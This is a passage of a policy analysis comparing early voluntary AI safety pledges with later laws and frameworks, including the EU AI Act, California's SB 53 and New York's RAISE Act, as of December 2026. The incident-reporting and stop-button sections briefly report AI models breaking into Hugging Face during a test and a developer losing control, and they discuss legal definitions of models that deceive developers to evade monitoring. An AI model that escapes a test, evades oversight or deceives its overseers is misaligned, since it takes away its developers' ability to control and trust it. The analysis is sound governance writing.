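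If the company chooses the outside firm, pays it and can replace it after a bad result, the firm has a reason to stage easy thefts. A government institute or an industry body could assign the firms instead. Somebody also has to decide beforehand what counts as detection, or the company may claim success because an employee noticed the theft a week later.

Precisely worded promises have drawbacks. A company might focus on the two staged thefts and neglect other dangers, such as outside hackers. A 24-hour limit may be too long in two years, when a thief could copy the weights faster, so the promise would need a revision date. Some companies would also refuse to sign. The six signatories of the 2026 Accord have accepted dates for hiring auditors and adopting minimum standards, but they have not promised to publish the auditors' findings.

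## How do the early statements compare with later laws and international frameworks?

California can now fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework. When companies promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish such frameworks, they faced little more than embarrassment if they didn't follow through. Legislators have made other early requests mandatory too. At least one large jurisdiction now requires developers of the most capable models to assess them for severe risks, secure them, publish information about them and report serious incidents. Legislators have done the least to require that systems can be stopped, although expert committees in Japan, Europe and China had all asked for this.

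### The rules and their status in December 2026

The G7 published its voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, under Japan's presidency. The OECD has run a reporting scheme for the code since February 2025. Companies answer a questionnaire about how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes the answers without verifying them. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, note an update to the scheme in May 2026, but the G7 leaders did not mention it in their June summit texts.

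The EU AI Act has separate rules for risky uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and for general-purpose models. Developers have extra duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above a certain amount of training computation. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to fulfil these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, must still show compliance with the Act by other means, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

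In mid-2026 the EU postponed most of the rules on high-risk uses, partly because the technical standards were missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU only gained time.

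| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Scope | Enforcer | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct | Voluntary, with OECD reporting | Developers of advanced AI | Nobody | None |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Developers and deployers | Mainly national authorities | The same |
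| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for companies with revenue over $500 million | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | As in California | Attorney general and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines | High-impact and generative AI; safety duties above 10²⁶ operations | Science ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
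| China's generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | Services for the public | Internet regulator and other agencies | Set by other laws |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Third version, September 2026 | Developers, service providers and users | Nobody | None |

(An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, during training. The figure 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, so California's threshold is ten times higher than the EU's.)

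### Testing before release

The companies that promised the White House in 2023 to red-team their models named no result that would stop a release. The AI Act makes testing compulsory for models with systemic risk, and the code of practice sets out a procedure. A company whose next model may be good at hacking would go about it roughly like this:

1. Before release, it writes a framework that divides hacking ability into tiers, based on things it can measure. At least one tier has to lie beyond what current models can do.
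2. It estimates when it might develop a model that goes beyond the highest tier reached so far, which gives the authorities time to prepare.
3. It chooses trigger points for lighter tests along the way, for instance each time the training computation doubles or more people get access to the model.
4. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and continues only if it is.

The last step resembles the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high. The company still defines the risk tiers itself, but the Commission can now demand the evidence, evaluate the model and impose a fine, which no government could do under the Seoul commitments.

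SB 53 has no such rule. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company "approaches" setting thresholds, assessing its models and reviewing the results before deployment. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no law sets "a substantive standard a frontier model must meet before release".

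Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking a promise to stop only if it wrote that promise into its framework, which gives companies a reason to be vague. They may also weaken a framework at any time if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhang and colleagues report that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. The company cited collective action problems, meaning roughly that one developer's pause achieves little while the others carry on. Nothing suggests that fear of a fine influenced the decision, but SB 53 did not prevent the change.

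China's 2023 measures come closest to a licence. A company whose generative service could influence public opinion has to register its model and pass a security assessment before launch. It must show, among other things, that the model upholds core socialist values and doesn't discriminate. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, so a model could probably pass even if it were dangerously good at designing pathogens.

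The US government relies on a June 2026 executive order that lets developers give it up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order never directly mentions testing and expressly rules out compulsory licences. In September, the campaign group ARI (2026) and 27 other organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, asked President Trump to publish the framework behind the order.

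### The ability to stop a system

The European experts wanted organisations to have a "stop button" or a way to abort an operation safely. The AI Act legally requires nearly the same thing. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

But the EU has postponed this rule, along with others. It will apply in December 2027 to uses like sorting job applications, and in August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts. The later date is more than nine years after the experts published their question.

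The Act does not require general-purpose models to have an off switch. The Commission can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, which would protect customers. Such an order would do little about a model still in the laboratory, like the unreleased one that took part in the Hugging Face break-in.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed Wiener's narrower SB 53, which lists a model "evading the control" of its developer among the catastrophic risks but does not require anyone to be able to stop it.

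The governor has since changed course. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release of 18 November, presents recommendations that companies have verified protocols for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. These are only proposals, though legislators introduced a series of AI bills when their new session began in December. Moses explains that a California bill usually takes effect the January after it passes, so an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would apply from 2028. Legislators could make it apply sooner by attaching it to the budget or by adding an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds majority.

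South Korea requires businesses that offer high-impact AI, for example in healthcare, to arrange human supervision. China's expert committee wrote in 2021 that people should be able to suspend an AI system at any time, but the 2023 measures do not include this as a general right. The Safety Governance Framework, which is not binding, has included a principle on preventing loss of control since 2025.

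Chinese officials can act quickly without such a rule. When the open-source agent OpenClaw spread through technology companies and local governments in early 2026, the central government restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. A national cybersecurity team had warned that the agent might misunderstand its user and delete important emails and data. Anyone outside the restricted organizations could continue to run the software.

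### Security of the model

Companies published less evidence on protecting model weights than on any other 2023 White House promise. California has since put that promise into law in similar words, requiring large developers to describe in their frameworks how they protect "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The G7 code likewise calls for physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders. The AI Act requires an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for models with systemic risk and the equipment they run on.

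The Commission can decide that a company's security is not "adequate", even though the term is vague. California's attorney general has a harder task, because a company that describes weak security in its framework and then provides exactly that has probably obeyed SB 53.

In California, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident, which the developer must report, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The state might therefore not learn of a theft until somebody had used the model to hurt people. New York's definition of an incident contains the same condition. Signatories of the EU code, by contrast, have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

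### Disclosure to the public

In 2023 the companies promised a public report on each significant new model, but they could leave out dangerous findings. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a report by the day of release that states the model's intended uses, supported languages and general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found and to what extent outside evaluators took part.

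SB 53 still lets a company remove trade secrets or details that would endanger security from what it publishes, but the company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. If the attorney general later suspects that the company hid an embarrassing result, they should be able to compare the original with the published version. The 2023 commitments had no similar requirements. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

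EU rules give more information to officials and less to the public. Developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training data. Those that signed the safety chapter of the code send their frameworks and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, and publish summaries only where this helps assess or reduce the risks. This protects sensitive details but leaves outsiders like METR with less material for checking companies' claims.

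The companies' answers in the OECD scheme are public, but they describe general practices rather than how particular models performed in tests. In China, the assessments go mainly to the regulator. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only 3 of 13 Chinese developers had published results of their risk evaluations.

### Reporting of incidents

Few early statements dealt with incidents in any detail. Canada's 2023 code includes a database of reported incidents, which the developer keeps for itself. The later rules go much further by requiring companies to report incidents to a government by a deadline.

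| | Ordinary deadline | Urgent cases |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Up to 15 days, depending on the harm | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | 72 hours | 24 hours, as in California |

The deadline is less important than the definition of an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and the break-in fits none of them well:

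- Somebody steals or tampers with a frontier model's weights, and a person dies or is injured. Nobody reported any injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises. This means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property, from a single incident. The known damage was far smaller.
- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury. California alleges that OpenAI did lose control, but again nobody was hurt.
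- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This is the only arguable category. It would depend on whether the models had deceived OpenAI or simply found a way out that nobody was watching.

Pho (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* and reports that Wiener considers the omission a mistake. New York's 72-hour deadline would not have helped, because the state's definitions are nearly the same as California's.

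SB 53 gives the state another way to learn about risks from models that large developers use internally. Developers send the state confidential summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for these models, normally every three months. Because the developers assess the risks themselves, the summaries will not include any risk they have overlooked.

A Chinese guide from September 2025 defines incidents more broadly, with ten categories and four levels of severity. It covers cyberattacks generated by AI, so an incident like the Hugging Face break-in would probably count. But the guide is only a recommendation. The binding measures of 2023 address a different problem, requiring companies to report illegal content to the authorities.

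### Documented descent and mere resemblance

Two early texts have a documented influence on later laws. The AI Act cites the European experts' 2019 guidelines in one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) and repeats their seven requirements. Recitals are not legally binding, but the Act's stop-button provision shows that the experts' ideas also reached the binding articles. An earlier version of the Act's basic approach, stricter rules for riskier uses, appears in the policy recommendations that the same group published in June 2019.

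California's legislators stated the origin of their law even more plainly. They declared that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as a best practice but did not all report consistently and sufficiently, so the law made reporting compulsory.

New York then borrowed from California. It had passed a different text in June 2025, but in the final version, published by the New York State Senate, legislators replaced that article with a new one. The new requirements for frameworks use the same language as California's, according to a law firm's note, Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring both states. Such frameworks began as a practice at a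 few companies, became a pledge in Seoul, and are therefore now part of the law in three American states.

The G7 code says that it builds on the OECD principles. Most of its 11 actions also resemble the White House commitments of three months earlier, including those on watermarks and society's greatest challenges. The American government took part in both and said in July 2023 that its commitments supported Japan's work in the G7. Some borrowing is very likely, though the published texts do not show who took which wording from whom.

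China's generative AI measures took effect 16 months before Chinese companies signed their safety pledge, so the measures cannot have been based on the pledge. The 2019 principles came before the measures, but advisers to the science ministry wrote the principles, while the internet regulator led the work on the measures. Both the principles and the measures include general aims such as fairness and transparency, but these appear in nearly every document on AI.

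South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit. The act's duty to assess and reduce the risks of very large models resembles the summit's commitments. Korean legislators had been debating AI bills since 2020, so the law would probably have passed without the summit, though the summit may have influenced its safety provisions.

### What the laws added

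Computing thresholds make it much easier to tell which developers have duties. A company can count the operations in a training run, whereas nobody could measure whether a model was more powerful "overall" than the frontier, as the White House commitments required. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by dividing the training into stages. But engineers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a dangerous model might stay below it. California's Department of Technology therefore has to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

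Legislators also defined severe risk in numbers. The American limit of 50 people or $1 billion leaves less room for argument than the word "severe" in the Seoul commitments. The limit is also so high that an AI-driven theft of $900 million from a bank in one attack would not count as a catastrophe under SB 53.

Fines are new too, and the maximums vary greatly. The EU's is 3 per cent of annual turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. California's is $1 million, and South Korea's is about $20,000.

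The European experts called for whistleblower protection in 2019, and California's SB 53 now gives it to some employees. Frontier developers may not punish these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger, and large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Others, such as a salesperson who sees alarming test results, must rely on California's general law, which protects people who report legal violations. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow definition to late amendments. New York's final law has no whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

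### What the laws left out

The American laws on frontier models do not cover bias, privacy or helping users, subjects that took up much of the early principles. They also apply only to developers, so a bank that uses a frontier model in its mortgage chat has no duties under SB 53. Japan's experts, the OECD and Canada had all given deployers some responsibility.

This narrowing makes sense because a short law about catastrophes is easier to pass and enforce than a long one about everything. The EU tried to keep nearly everything, and much of what it kept has been delayed until 2027 or 2028. It moved quickly on outright bans. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine forbidden practices. Eight of the bans, including one on social scoring, have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, took effect in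 December 2026.

American law does not include the early statements' promise to stop. The June 2025 version of New York's law would have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law does not. Canada's 2023 code calls for an outside audit before a system's public release, and SB 1047 would have required one every year, but California and New York now only require a large developer to describe how it uses third parties.

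California passed two laws on AI auditors in 2026, but neither requires a developer to hire one. SB 813 lets the state approve verification organisations, and a company that uses one may cite this in court if somebody sues it over harm from its AI. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors from 2029. The November recommendations would go further and make independent testing compulsory at every stage, from training to deployment.

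### Attempts to override the states

As of December 2026, no federal law has overridden these state laws. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, and a Justice Department task force now targets California's laws, among others. But Zhang and colleagues note that a president generally cannot cancel a state law without an act of Congress.

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, arguing that it is "inherently interstate" and affects foreign policy and national security (proposal reproduced in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). States could still enforce general laws, such as those against fraud. That exception matters for California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies partly on consumer protection law, but it would probably not exempt SB 53.

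A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on model development for three years. Nobody had formally introduced it by December, when Newsweek published *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Companies therefore have to prepare for state rules that might not last.

New York is preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general announced the unit on 17 November and that large developers must register with the state by 1 January. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a successor bill that includes audits by state-licensed firms and possible limits on the computing power that AI companies use.

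### Do voluntary statements prepare the ground for law or postpone it?

Supporters of voluntary statements see them as a way for companies to test practices before legislators make the ones that work compulsory. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, made this argument for safety frameworks, which he hoped would serve as prototypes for regulation. Critics such as Metzinger reply that pledges let governments appear to act while doing nothing.

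Europe's experience seems to support the view that voluntary guidelines can lead to law. The experts published their guidelines in 2019, the Commission proposed a law in 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024 with the experts' requirements in a recital. The Commission has again sought voluntary action first through its AI Pact, which invites companies to follow the Act's key duties before they apply.

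But the guidelines did not cause the decision to legislate. Ursula von der Leyen, then a candidate for president of the Commission, promised a law on AI in July 2019, when organisations had only just begun to try out the experts' questions. The guidelines also called for "a proper procedure" for various tasks but left the hardest work, defining "proper", undone. The standards bodies were still working on that definition seven years later. If the voluntary period had produced tested measurements, the EU might not have needed the delay.

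California is a better example of a voluntary pledge preparing the way for a law. Its law came only 16 months after the Seoul pledge, and legislators could show that frameworks were practicable because the largest companies already had them. The drawback is that the law is built on the companies' own documents. Stelling and colleagues warn that it remains legally unclear what would violate a framework. For example, it would be hard to show that a company had violated a statement that it "may consider" a pause.

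The federal government's record best supports the critics' argument. The White House presented the 2023 commitments as a bridge to government action, but more than three years later Congress has not passed a law to replace them. In March 2026 the administration openly treated voluntary measures as a substitute for new regulation when it asked Congress not to create a new body to regulate AI, and to rely on existing regulators and "industry-led standards".

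Even so, it is difficult to show that the pledges caused the delay. The Trump administration opposed new rules for its own reasons, and Congress might have failed to agree on a law even without the pledges. Similarly, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 four months after the Seoul summit, but his main stated objection was that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people use them.

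The difference between Europe and the United States lies mostly in who collected the statements. The European Commission, which appointed the experts, could propose a law and soon wanted one. The White House could obtain promises but could not legislate, and the next president did not want a law. Pledges seem to help legislators write a law once they have decided to have one, but they have much less influence on that decision. In California, the incidents of 2026 did more to change the governor's mind than any pledge had.

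Some signatories are now asking for laws. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in December 2026 that governments will need to define "the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027. This counts against the idea that companies make promises only to avoid legislation, although a large company may prefer one national law to different laws in every state.
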